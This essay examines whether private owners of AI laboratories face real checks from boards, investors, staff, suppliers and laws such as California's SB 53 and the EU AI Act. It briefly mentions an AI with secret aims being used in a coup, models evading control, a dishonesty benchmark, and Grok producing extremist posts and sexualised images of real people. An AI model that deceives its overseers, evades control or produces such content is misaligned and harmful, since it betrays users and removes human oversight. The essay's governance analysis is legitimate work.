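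The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that society already discourages independent action too much, through social pressure, punishment and lost funding, and that a rule of conformity would slow progress further. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from people who ignored their contemporaries. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War and would probably have lost a vote on the leak among those with access. A commenter on the essay suggests thinking independently but acting together, which would preserve disagreement without letting the most optimistic person decide.

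Armstrong accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions usually keep the problem under control. A chemist who is too optimistic about a new drug does little harm, because years of trials follow. The curse matters more for rare disasters, new technologies and poorly regulated fields, and Armstrong expected future AI to involve all three. This distinction seems a better guide than a general rule of conformity or a general defence of mavericks, because the danger depends on whether anyone can catch the mistake before it spreads.

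### Private geoengineering

The closest analogue to a billionaire who trains a dangerous model with good intentions is "Greenfinger". The climate expert David Victor used this name in 2008 for a hypothetical rich person who appoints himself the planet's protector, pays for a solar geoengineering scheme and does great harm by accident. Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight away, for example with sulphate particles high in the atmosphere. Armstrong wrote in 2016 that most cities could probably afford such a project, but thought it very unlikely that a project would start over the objections of the rest of the world.

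Luke Iseman, a former director of hardware at the start-up incubator Y Combinator, has since tried this on a very small scale. He co-founded Make Sunsets, a company that releases balloons carrying sulphur dioxide, though far too little to change global temperatures. In Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat*, he said that "we shouldn't have to ask permission" to try to fix the climate. After early launches from Mexico, the Mexican government announced in January 2023 that it would prohibit such experiments.

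The very rich have mostly funded other people's work on solar geoengineering. *Solar Geoengineering Could Become the “New Form of Denial”* (Thompson, 2023) reports that Bill Gates and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz have put millions of dollars into such projects. A study published by the Heinrich Böll Foundation (2026) cites earlier research that traced most of the funding between 2008 and 2020 to technology, finance and a small group of billionaire philanthropists, and it reports a sharp rise in funding since. The company Stardust has disclosed little about its technology but appears to want governments as customers, in which case governments would decide whether to use it.

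Eighteen years after Victor coined the name, no private Greenfinger has measurably cooled the planet. This is some evidence that people who could afford a drastic step often don't take it. But geoengineering offers a private owner little profit and would have to continue for decades, while governments could see it and stop it. A frontier model can earn money, its owner can train it lawfully inside a building, and its weights, once published, keep circulating after the owner stops paying. Billionaires may therefore have held back because of these features of geoengineering more than because of any general restraint.

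### What owners have to lose

An AI company's owner who attempted a coup would risk a fortune, a reputation and a comfortable life, and would be easy for the police to find. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, argued that even a 5% chance that an AI had secret aims of its own should deter the head of a laboratory from using it in a coup. Davidson answered that companies may already be willing to release a model at that level of risk, so a plotter might not see much extra danger. But he accepted that a coup would probably require deploying the AI faster and more widely, and that fear of losing control of it would make some people hesitate.

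Other powerful people also deter a takeover. As 80,000 Hours points out, most of them would lose out if one small group took control, so they have strong reasons to stop it. The threat of punishment is less of a deterrent to a plotter who expects to succeed and then control the courts.

Deterrence works best against malice, because a malicious owner has to hide a crime that would make them lose almost everything, though someone who doesn't care about survival may ignore the threat. It should also discourage most open attempts to seize power. It may fail against someone who acts on principle, as the staff of *The Progressive* did when they published knowing that people would identify them. It does least against sincere misjudgment, since an owner who expects no harm won't expect punishment, and an owner whom nobody can overrule may not hear about the mistake in time.

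Racing is harder to deter than the size of these fortunes suggests. Suppose an owner worth $100 billion sees a 1% chance that a project will do $2 trillion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $20 billion. A court can't take more than the owner has, so the owner's expected loss is at most $1 billion, and an expected profit of $5 billion would make the project look worthwhile to the owner. The threat of prison would change this calculation, but only if what the owner did was a crime.

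Knowing an owner's name is also not enough to hold them responsible. If strangers use published weights in an attack, investigators have to trace the model and then show that the owner should answer for what others did with it. A laboratory hidden behind shell companies might escape notice until after the attack. When harm is irreversible, punishment protects people only if the owner feared it beforehand. Australians knew who had released rabbits there, for example, but that didn't help them get rid of the rabbits.

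## Who inside a company can stop its owner

Premise 4, that nobody reliably checks the people who can fund a frontier model, depends partly on whether a company's own directors, investors and staff can stop them. At xAI and Meta, one person has enough votes to choose the board. Nobody has that power alone at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, though people inside those companies have also found it hard to overrule their leaders.

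### Ten votes for one

A company can issue shares that carry different numbers of votes. Suppose one person holds a fraction s of all the shares, each with ten votes, and everyone else's shares have one vote each. That person's portion of the votes is

10s ÷ (1 + 9s),

which passes one half when s passes 1/11. Someone with slightly more than 9.1% of the company can therefore outvote all the other shareholders combined.

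Meta is close to this simple case. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, owns about 13% of the company, according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX* (2026). The formula gives a holding of that size 60% of the votes. His actual share of the votes is more than 61%, according to a shareholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*.

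Musk holds 82.4% of the votes at SpaceX, almost all of them (81.1 points) through Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Class B holders can also elect a majority of the board by themselves, so Musk could lose his overall majority and still choose most of the directors if he kept most of the Class B votes. Only Class B holders can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. Fortune (2026) reports that the overseers of several funds objected in a letter that he can be fired only if he votes against himself.

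Shareholders who believe that directors have harmed a company can often sue them on its behalf. At SpaceX, they need 3% of the shares to sue, a stake worth about $53 billion at the offer price of $135. They would also have to prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act outside the company's powers. A merely reckless decision would probably survive such a suit. Wang reports for Reuters that SpaceX's rules also force some disputes into arbitration.

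Musk told *The Economist* in July that he needed this control to focus on the next five to ten years, according to Webull. Founders often defend their control this way, and rockets and data centres do take years to pay off. In early 2024 he asked for less control at Tesla, about 25% of the votes, which he described as "enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned."

### What a private company can change quietly

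SpaceX at least has to publish its voting rules. A private company may have no outside directors, and its owners can change its purpose without telling the public. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades nine AI companies, describes such a change at xAI. In April 2023, a month after incorporating in Nevada, xAI became a benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public benefit as well as profit. It dropped that status in May 2024 without announcing the change, and a year later it was still describing itself in court as a benefit corporation.

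OpenAI and Anthropic have more obstacles to such a change. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls the company that sells ChatGPT, and a committee of the foundation oversees safety. Anthropic has a trust whose five members have no financial stake in the company. The trust can appoint and remove a growing portion of the directors, eventually a majority, and its members choose their own successors. However, a large enough majority of stockholders can change this arrangement.

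Google DeepMind is part of Google and has no comparable structure. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also has shares with ten votes each. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a narrow majority of the votes between them, so they could overrule the other shareholders only by acting together.

### Directors and investors

Directors can refuse to approve a plan, demand information or replace the chief executive, but they are a weak check on someone who can replace them first. SpaceX's board includes its finance chief, a Google executive and several investors, according to IBTimes UK's *Musk to Seize Total Control of SpaceX IPO*. One of the investors is Antonio Gracias, whose firm leases equipment to xAI. The directors may give Musk frank advice, and a public resignation would embarrass him, but he elects them and they can't outvote him.

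Boardroom Alpha's *Meta Platforms Inc (META) 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) lists 11 of Meta's 12 director nominees as independent, which means roughly that they don't work for Meta or have important business ties to it. They still depend on Zuckerberg's votes to stay on the board, so their formal independence doesn't ensure that they can stop him.

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and investors pressed for his return. He was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. The case shows that a board with the legal power to remove a leader also needs the support of people who could take the company's work elsewhere. It does not show how staff would react if the board dismissed a leader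 to stop the release of a dangerous model, because the directors did not claim that Altman was about to release one.

Investors can try to outvote an owner. At Meta's annual meeting in May 2026, the shares present carried about 5.2 billion votes, based on share counts in Meta (2026). Zuckerberg held 3.4 billion of those votes, or 66%. A proposal to give every share one vote failed, with 26.5% in favour (*Meta AGM Results*). If Zuckerberg cast all his votes against it, more than three quarters of the other votes supported it.

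The same calculation suggests that these investors would not have been a check on AI even with equal votes. A proposal for oversight of how Meta uses data for AI got 10.2%, or about 30% of the votes other than Zuckerberg's. One on data protection and AI chatbots got only about a fifth. In 2025 a human-rights proposal did better but still fell short of half, with more than 46% of the independent votes by the calculation in ICCR's *Meta SEC Filing* (2026). Most shareholders want a return on their money, and they may oppose a safety measure that an owner would have accepted.

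Investors can sometimes restrain an owner better by refusing to invest than by voting, as long as the company needs their money. xAI's investors could have demanded conditions in each of its funding rounds. Now that SpaceX has sold shares to the public and makes an operating profit, Musk has less reason to accept conditions from anyone.

### Safety staff and people who leave

A safety team can test a model and advise against releasing it, but the company's leaders may disagree. At OpenAI, they can override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that reviews risks. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute could not identify a body at Google DeepMind that can halt a release without executives' agreement, and they criticised Meta's framework for giving the board no power over releases. Anthropic has an officer responsible for its safety policy and has committed to outside reviews, which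 makes a breach harder to hide. So at several companies without a controlling owner, the safety staff mainly advise.

Employees may also report a danger to someone outside their chain of command. The institute scored each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. The institute gives zero when it finds no information, and xAI answered its questions in late 2025 but did not return the 2026 survey, so xAI's actual policy may deserve a higher score. The criterion most relevant to complaints about an owner is whether the company has a separate channel for reports on senior executives and directors. OpenAI and Google got full marks on it, while Anthropic, Meta and xAI got zero.

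Written policies are also a poor guide to what happens to people who speak out. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Meta policy director who published a critical memoir, faces penalties of $50,000 each time she breaks a ban on disparaging the company. Retaliation is hard to establish from outside because companies usually give another reason for a dismissal. OpenAI dismissed an executive, Ryan Beiermeister, in January 2026 after she opposed a planned erotica feature, but gave sexual discrimination as the reason.

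Refusal works best when many employees refuse together and the company can't easily replace them. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract expire. But Google has since dropped its ban on military applications, as have several of its competitors.

Leaving is a weaker form of protest because the work can continue. By mid-February 2026, at least six of xAI's eleven co-founders other than Musk had left, and more followed. Igor Babuschkin left to start an investment firm that would support AI safety research, and Greg Yang said he had Lyme disease. Musk said that xAI had reorganised to work faster and had parted with some people as a result. None of this shows that the founders left over a safety dispute. But the company depended little on them, since six months later it released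 Grok 4.6, which almost matched the best models in the world.

### The safety ratings

Some commentators argue that developers under one person's control are worse on safety. They contrast xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, a Chinese company controlled by its founder Liang Wenfeng, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The 2026 index, whose overall score runs from 0 to 4.3, fits this claim at first sight.

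| Company | Safety score | One person in control? | Company or AI laboratory began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | No | 2021 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | No | 2015 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | No | 2010 |
| Meta | 1.32 | Yes | 2013 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | No | 2019 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No | 2009 |
| xAI | 0.65 | Yes | 2023 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | Yes | 2023 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | No | 2023 |

Seven outside experts each graded the companies in up to six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to June 3, 2026. The areas include tests for dangerous capabilities, harm already done, and plans for controlling much more capable AI. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the areas, which gave even Anthropic only a C+.

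The index relies mostly on what companies publish, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure. This matters for xAI, which ignored the survey for the first time and fell from fourth place to seventh. Two indicators are whether a company answered the survey and whether it endorsed a statement against building superintelligence, so xAI's silence counted directly against it. The evidence also predates the safety upgrades that came with Grok 4.7 in September.

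Another problem is that the index awards points for the company structures that this comparison is meant to test. A company with an independent trust gets credit for having one, whether or not it behaves any better. But leaving out the governance area doesn't change the order of the six companies in the original claim, so those points don't produce the gap.

Other ratings add less support than they seem to, because they aren't fully independent. The institute uses indicators and some evidence from SaferAI, a French non-profit that scores companies' published plans for managing risk. In July 2025, SaferAI ranked xAI last of five companies with 18%, but it scored Meta (22%) slightly above Google DeepMind (20%). A company can also score well for a detailed plan that it doesn't follow.

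### xAI's framework and Grok's failures

xAI's framework is more precise than its grade might suggest. The version of August 2025 allowed a release if the model answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on subjects such as biological weapons. It also required the model to be dishonest in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test that puts pressure on a model to contradict what it believes. Many competitors use vaguer limits that outsiders can't check. The second limit is very lenient, though, and the institute's reviewers found no person or body with the job of deciding what happens when a model exceeds a limit. They called the limits "effectively non-binding".

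The first of two public scandals that contributed to xAI's reputation came on July 8, 2025, when Grok praised Hitler in replies to users on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, and four days later it apologised for what it called "horrific behavior". It blamed a change to the software around the model, which had given Grok old instructions for 16 hours and led it to echo extremist posts. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please its users. xAI released Grok 4 the day after the posts.

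In the first weeks of 2026, X users got Grok to undress people in photographs, including minors. xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers. In mid-January it said it had blocked all users from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, and that anyone who used it to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. The index gave xAI an F for current harms, and its reviewers cited these images.

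Both scandals are good evidence of weak testing before release but weaker evidence about Musk's control. Two earlier incidents, in February and May 2025, followed changes to Grok's standing instructions that xAI called unauthorised. xAI then began publishing those instructions. If that account is right, the problem was that staff could change the product without review. Companies with other kinds of ownership have had serious failures too. OpenAI and Google face lawsuits that blame chatbots for suicides.

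### Whether nine companies show a pattern

If control had no effect on the scores, the three owner-controlled companies would still fill the bottom three of the six places one time in 20. That figure overstates the evidence, because people proposed the rule after seeing similar ratings. Including the other three companies weakens the evidence further. If none of them counts as owner-controlled, the owner-controlled developers rank fourth, seventh and eighth out of nine, and three companies picked at random would do at least as badly about one time in five.

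Late entry fits the scores better. The three companies that began in 2023 have the three lowest scores, and one of them, Mistral, has several founders and large outside investors. A new company has had less time to build a safety team and is trying to catch up with competitors that already have good models and paying customers. But this explanation was also formed after seeing the scores, so it is no better proven than the other one.

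The two explanations may be hard to separate in xAI's case. It built its data centres unusually fast, which is easier when one person can approve everything. Lack of money is a poor excuse for a company that spends so much on equipment. Market position may also matter. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which can lose their own customers if a model misbehaves, while Grok reached the public through a social network whose owner advertised Grok's lack of restraint. The Chinese companies score low partly because they answer to regulators and publish fewer voluntary promises.

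Comparing a company's grades over time is a slightly better test because the owner stays the same. *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024* reports that Meta failed the institute's index that year. In 2026 it got a D+. Zuckerberg controlled Meta throughout, so his control can't explain the improvement, though it may have made it easier to change direction once he wanted to. Reviewers noticed that Meta took the risks of advanced AI more seriously after it reorganised its leadership.

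### One reckless outlier

The argument against individual control can rest on owners differing more from one another than committees do, even if they are no worse on average. A board, a safety team and nervous investors tend to push a company towards what its competitors do, while a single owner can be much more careful or much more reckless than everybody else.

Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster over some period. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. Now suppose four of them become more careful and halve their risk to 1%, while the fifth becomes reckless and raises its risk to 20%. The total rises to 23%, although most developers have improved.

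A wider spread is harmful because recklessness can add far more risk than care can remove. A developer that starts at 2% risk can lower it by at most two percentage points. If the careful developers' improvements matched the reckless one's deterioration, the total risk would hardly change. As with the unilateralist's curse, the least cautious member of the group matters most, but here the cause is how the companies are run and not only an error of judgment.

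The figures are based on the assumption that a cautious company can't restrain the others. If one of the five stopped all work, the total would fall only from 9.6% to 7.8%. A halt by the leading company could have a larger effect, since followers learn from its published methods and train on its models' outputs. It might also persuade others to stop. But customers and researchers might move to a less careful competitor.

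### An owner who orders a halt

People who defend individual control reply that a single owner can stop a dangerous project when an organisation can't. The owner presumably doesn't want to die in a catastrophe, and nobody can block the decision to stop. In a large company, each manager may see the danger but assume that stopping is somebody else's job. They add that if the industry is already heading for disaster, the more varied behaviour of individual owners gives at least some chance that one of them will act differently.

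A committee's voting rule greatly affects how likely it is to stop a project. Suppose the evidence of danger is ambiguous, and any one person has a 30% chance of deciding to stop. A sole owner would stop the project 30% of the time. Five directors who judge independently and need a majority would stop it only 16% of the time. If any one of the five could veto the project, they would stop it 83% of the time.

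Vetoes can also stop safe projects. If each director has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe project, five directors with vetoes would block 41% of safe projects, while a majority vote would block about 1%. Real directors discuss the evidence and influence one another, so all these numbers are too extreme. Still, a company that wanted a better check than a sole owner provides could give a few well-informed people a veto over its most dangerous decisions and let a majority settle everything else.

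Self-preservation will lead an owner to stop only if they believe in the danger and think that stopping will help. Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. His company xAI incorporated the same month, so an owner who fears the technology can still decide to build it. A sole owner with a weak safety team may also never hear about a danger that would justify stopping.

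Companies with more diffuse control have a mixed record of restraint. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from general release in 2026 because the model could find and exploit software flaws, so a company without a controlling owner can decline to sell its best product. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all weakened earlier promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, and so has Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI now say they support the option of a pause if competitors in several countries stop at the same time and everyone can verify it, but neither has promised to stop first.

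## What laws and suppliers can see and stop

When one person owns a laboratory outright, its staff may be unable to refuse the owner's orders, so any reliable check has to come from outside. Suppose a billionaire founds such a laboratory in the United States and trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The laboratory has no revenue, and only the owner and staff use the model. Under current American law, the owner could probably do this without telling any government beforehand, unless the owner also controls a large company.

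### California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to any "frontier developer". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the statute, defines this as a person who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. A laboratory therefore becomes a frontier developer on the day training starts. But most of the duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

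Below that line, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The developer must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers. It must also publish a short report when it releases a model, but this laboratory never releases one.

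Even these duties have limited force. SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so the state cannot use them to fine a small one for concealing an incident. Employees can sue over retaliation, but the new protections cover only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. A laboratory that never hired a safety team might have no such employees, though an older California law protects other staff who report violations.

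SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". A cyberattack that the owner closely supervised would not meet the last condition. Using the model to plan a coup might not meet any of these conditions. Ordinary criminal law covers both acts, but it usually applies only after someone has committed a crime.

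### The owner's other companies

The revenue test also counts the revenue of affiliates. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, anyone the developer controls, or anyone under the same control. If the billionaire also controls a retailer with $600 million in sales, the laboratory is a large developer, however many shell companies stand in between. Musk's laboratory would be a large developer even if Grok had earned no revenue, because he controls SpaceX.

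The laboratory stays below the revenue threshold if the owner's money comes from a business the owner doesn't control, such as a listed company in which the owner has a minority stake, or from one the owner has already sold. SB 53 does not define control, so a court would have to decide, for example, whether Larry Page or Sergey Brin controls Alphabet, since they hold a majority of its votes only when they act together. The law does not define gross revenue either, so it is unclear whether selling $600 million of shares to pay for training counts as revenue. This matters because the owner is also an affiliate, and affiliates' revenue counts toward the threshold.

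California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover the company's own use of its models, so the requirement applies even if the company keeps a model private. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about 0.2% of the estimated cost of Grok 4's final training run. SB 53 doesn't give any California official the power to forbid a training run.

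### New York and Illinois

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, and has the same compute and revenue thresholds. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A laboratory with all its staff and computers in Tennessee would have no obligations under the act. If some of its engineers worked in Manhattan, it would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but, as in California, only large developers face penalties for failing to report.

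Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor must be competent in frontier model safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The audit covers the developer's safety framework, including how it manages internal use, so an auditor could learn about a model unknown to the public. The private laboratory would not need an audit because it has no revenue, but like any frontier developer, it would have to report incidents within 72 hours and respect whistleblowers' rights.

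Both states also require large developers to identify themselves. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, the enacted form of SB 315, requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before developing a frontier model in the state. A private company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. New York has nearly identical rules. For a publicly traded company the threshold is 50%, so if officials count shares rather than votes, the statement could leave out Musk, who has about 46% of SpaceX, and Zuckerberg, who has about 13% of Meta, though their control is already public knowledge. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which a billionaire might be willing to pay for privacy.

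These filing requirements are the closest the state laws come to a licence, because they apply before training begins. But a developer only has to file accurate information and pay its share of the administrative costs. Neither law lets officials reject a statement because the planned model looks dangerous.

New York's original law covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A run like Grok 4's would have met both thresholds even if its developer had no revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes how legislators then replaced the compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test. They also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million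 to $1 million. The new definition made compliance simpler for companies that operate in both states, but it also exempted a rich owner with no sales from most of the law.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has no revenue threshold, and its compute threshold is ten times lower. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights from theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026.

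However, the duties apply only to providers that place a model on the EU market. Under the Act's definition, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, this means supplying the model "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The private laboratory supplies its model to nobody, so the duties probably don't apply to it.

Internal use makes this less certain. The Commission treats a model as on the market if its developer uses it in a process that is essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affects the rights of people in the EU. A billionaire who used a model to screen European job applicants might therefore come under the Act. Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act, says that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that models used inside frontier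 companies generally count as being on the market because the companies build them into larger AI systems.

That argument is reasonable for a company that already does business in Europe. It is much harder to apply to an American laboratory with no European users and no effect on Europeans, because a recital helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create a duty by itself.

### Changing one fact at a time

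The table shows the duties the laboratory would have in the original case and after a single change. The New York duties begin in 2027, and the Illinois duties do too unless the table gives a later date.

| Case | California | New York and Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private, no revenue | Incident reports and whistleblower protection | Incident reports; whistleblower protection in Illinois | Probably nothing |
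| Launches a public product | Also a basic report at release | Also a basic report at release | Full safety duties if Europeans can use it |
| Owner controls a company with more than $500 million in revenue | Also a safety framework and regular summaries of internal risk | Also these, plus a disclosure statement; in Illinois, the framework and yearly audits start in 2028 | No change |
| Trains the model abroad | Unclear | Nothing in New York without a link to the state; unclear in Illinois | No change |

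Releasing a product to the public triggers limited disclosure in the United States. The basic report gives the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but only large developers have to include the results of their risk assessments. The revenue test uses the previous calendar year, so a laboratory whose product first earned enough in 2027 would not become a large developer until 2028.

Training abroad makes it harder for a US state to enforce its law, but may give the federal government more power. A data centre overseas usually needs American-designed chips, and US export controls restrict where the most advanced ones may go. Buying the same chips for a site in Texas requires no export licence.

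### What Washington can do without a licensing law

For a short time, the federal government had a rule that would have covered the private laboratory. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how President Biden's executive order on AI required companies to notify the government of frontier training runs and large data centres. The threshold for training runs was 10²⁶ FLOP, regardless of the company's revenue. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

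An order from June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. It explicitly did not require developers to get a license. The 30-day period would not apply to a laboratory that never releases its model, and the laboratory's owner could decline to take part.

The government has since shown that it can compel developers as well as make requests. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. The Anthropic case is stronger evidence than any of the state laws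 against premise 4, that nobody reliably checks these developers, because the government overruled a leading developer and the decision held for 19 days.

Using the same power against the private laboratory would be harder than using it against Anthropic, which had customers to cut off and whose models were publicly known. Export law mainly concerns transfers to other countries, but it can also cover sharing controlled technology with foreign nationals inside the United States. A laboratory with foreign engineers might therefore be vulnerable if officials learned about its model.

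Another weakness of discretion is that officials can use it against one owner and spare another. SpaceX launches satellites for the American military, so a serious quarrel with Musk would hurt the government. A published rule would at least let outsiders notice when officials failed to apply it.

### Chip makers and cloud companies

Frontier developers depend on few suppliers. Belfield points out that many steps in making advanced chips involve only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods on the international nuclear export list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Governments could use this concentration to let only developers that accept oversight accumulate large numbers of chips. American law does not impose this condition on domestic buyers.

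Unless the law requires it, a chip maker has little reason to question a customer who can pay. It knows the size of an order but usually not which model the buyer will train. Nvidia and AMD, as investors in xAI, also stood to gain from its growth. A supplier may still refuse a buyer whose project would embarrass it, or serve an unknown customer last. Either decision would slow a private laboratory down, but for commercial reasons that have little to do with safety.

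A cloud company can more easily notice a training run, because it operates the machines and can see how many work together and for how long. It can also switch them off. Belfield proposes that auditors of the largest data centres receive regular, anonymised reports on how customers use the chips. One version sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be in use for an undeclared run, and the auditor learns this without seeing the customer's data.

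A billionaire or company that buys its own chips avoids scrutiny by a cloud company, since it doesn't need to rent from one. But a private data centre needs a builder, electricity and permits, and these leave more public traces than a rental contract.

### Power, permits and the Memphis turbines

A utility can delay a large site's power connection for years if the local grid lacks capacity, and a county or other permitting body can refuse a building or pollution permit. But they examine electricity, water, noise and exhaust fumes, so a dangerous model would give them no reason to object if the site met their requirements.

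A company in a hurry may also build before regulators act. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, counted 35 of xAI's gas turbines at Colossus 1 in aerial photographs, and none had an air permit. xAI said that the turbines were temporary and complied with the law. Local officials accepted that units in place for less than a year were exempt.

The law centre disputed that exemption. In June it gave notice that it planned to sue under the Clean Air Act on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. The county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines in early July, and opponents appealed. A similar dispute followed over the turbines xAI installed across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power Colossus 2.

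By the time the permit arrived, Grok 3 had been public for more than four months and Grok 4 was days from release. xAI had already used the data centre to train both models, whether or not the exemption applied. It had the site running in 122 days, and most permit disputes take longer than that. A court order to switch off the turbines could have delayed training, but the case would have been about smog and public health, so xAI could have resumed with cleaner power.

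### Rules based on spending

The private laboratory avoids most of the state laws because legislators used revenue to decide which companies were large enough to regulate. California's legislature reasonably wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and a company with $500 million in revenue can afford lawyers and safety reports. But revenue is a poor measure of what an owner can build, since someone who sells shares can spend $5 billion on AI without having any customers.

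Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose using a developer's spending to decide whether it is regulated. Their sample rule covers an "individual or entity" that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. A billionaire who planned to spend that much would come under the rule before training began.

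Ball and Ramakrishnan also think spending is a better test than training compute. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it was almost certainly below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Regulators who count operations must decide whether to include failed runs and the compute that produced artificial training data, and developers can arrange their work to stay just under the threshold. A rule that covers the whole company can deal with dangers that don't come from any particular model, such as the theft of a secret training method.

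Other proposals have used smaller sums. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models that cost at least $100 million in computing power. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis, developers would have had to set up governance programmes before they started training. Illinois's HB 3506 also used $100 million but valued the compute at the market price of cloud computing, so it would cover someone who already owned the chips or borrowed them.

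A $1 billion spending threshold would miss a laboratory that spent $490 million on a run like Grok 4's and $300 million on experiments and staff. It would probably also have missed Z.ai, whose R&D compute cost $216 million. A $100 million threshold would cover both, but also companies far behind the frontier that might struggle with the paperwork. Because any fixed sum buys a more capable model each year, legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover everyone who could build a model of a given level of danger.

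Developers might split their spending among several companies to stay under the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that such tricks would be obvious. This is convincing for a well-known company, but less so for a private owner whose laboratory regulators have never heard of. Unlike a listed company, a billionaire's investment office usually doesn't publish audited accounts, and a plan to spend money is harder to prove than a sale.

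Regulators could check an owner's figures against the records of chip sellers and cloud companies, but only if the law required those suppliers to report large customers. That requirement would expose lawful research to officials and perhaps to competitors. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede they have no very good answer for dangerous models well behind the frontier. They warn that strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty.

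California could revisit the revenue test through SB 53, which requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, beginning by January 1, 2027. The department must consider how to make "large frontier developer" apply to "well-resourced" developers, and whether outsiders can verify who qualifies. The private laboratory is well resourced, but its spending would be hard to verify. A practical compromise would be to keep the 10²⁶ threshold and count a developer as large if it has $500 million in revenue or spends a similar amount on AI.

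### How long a private laboratory could stay secret

Belfield expected regulators to find frontier training easy to detect because it needs enormous, expensive sites. That is true of the largest projects. Belfield cites a forecast that a run in 2030 could use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Such a run would take tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, which a developer could not hide from a utility or a satellite.

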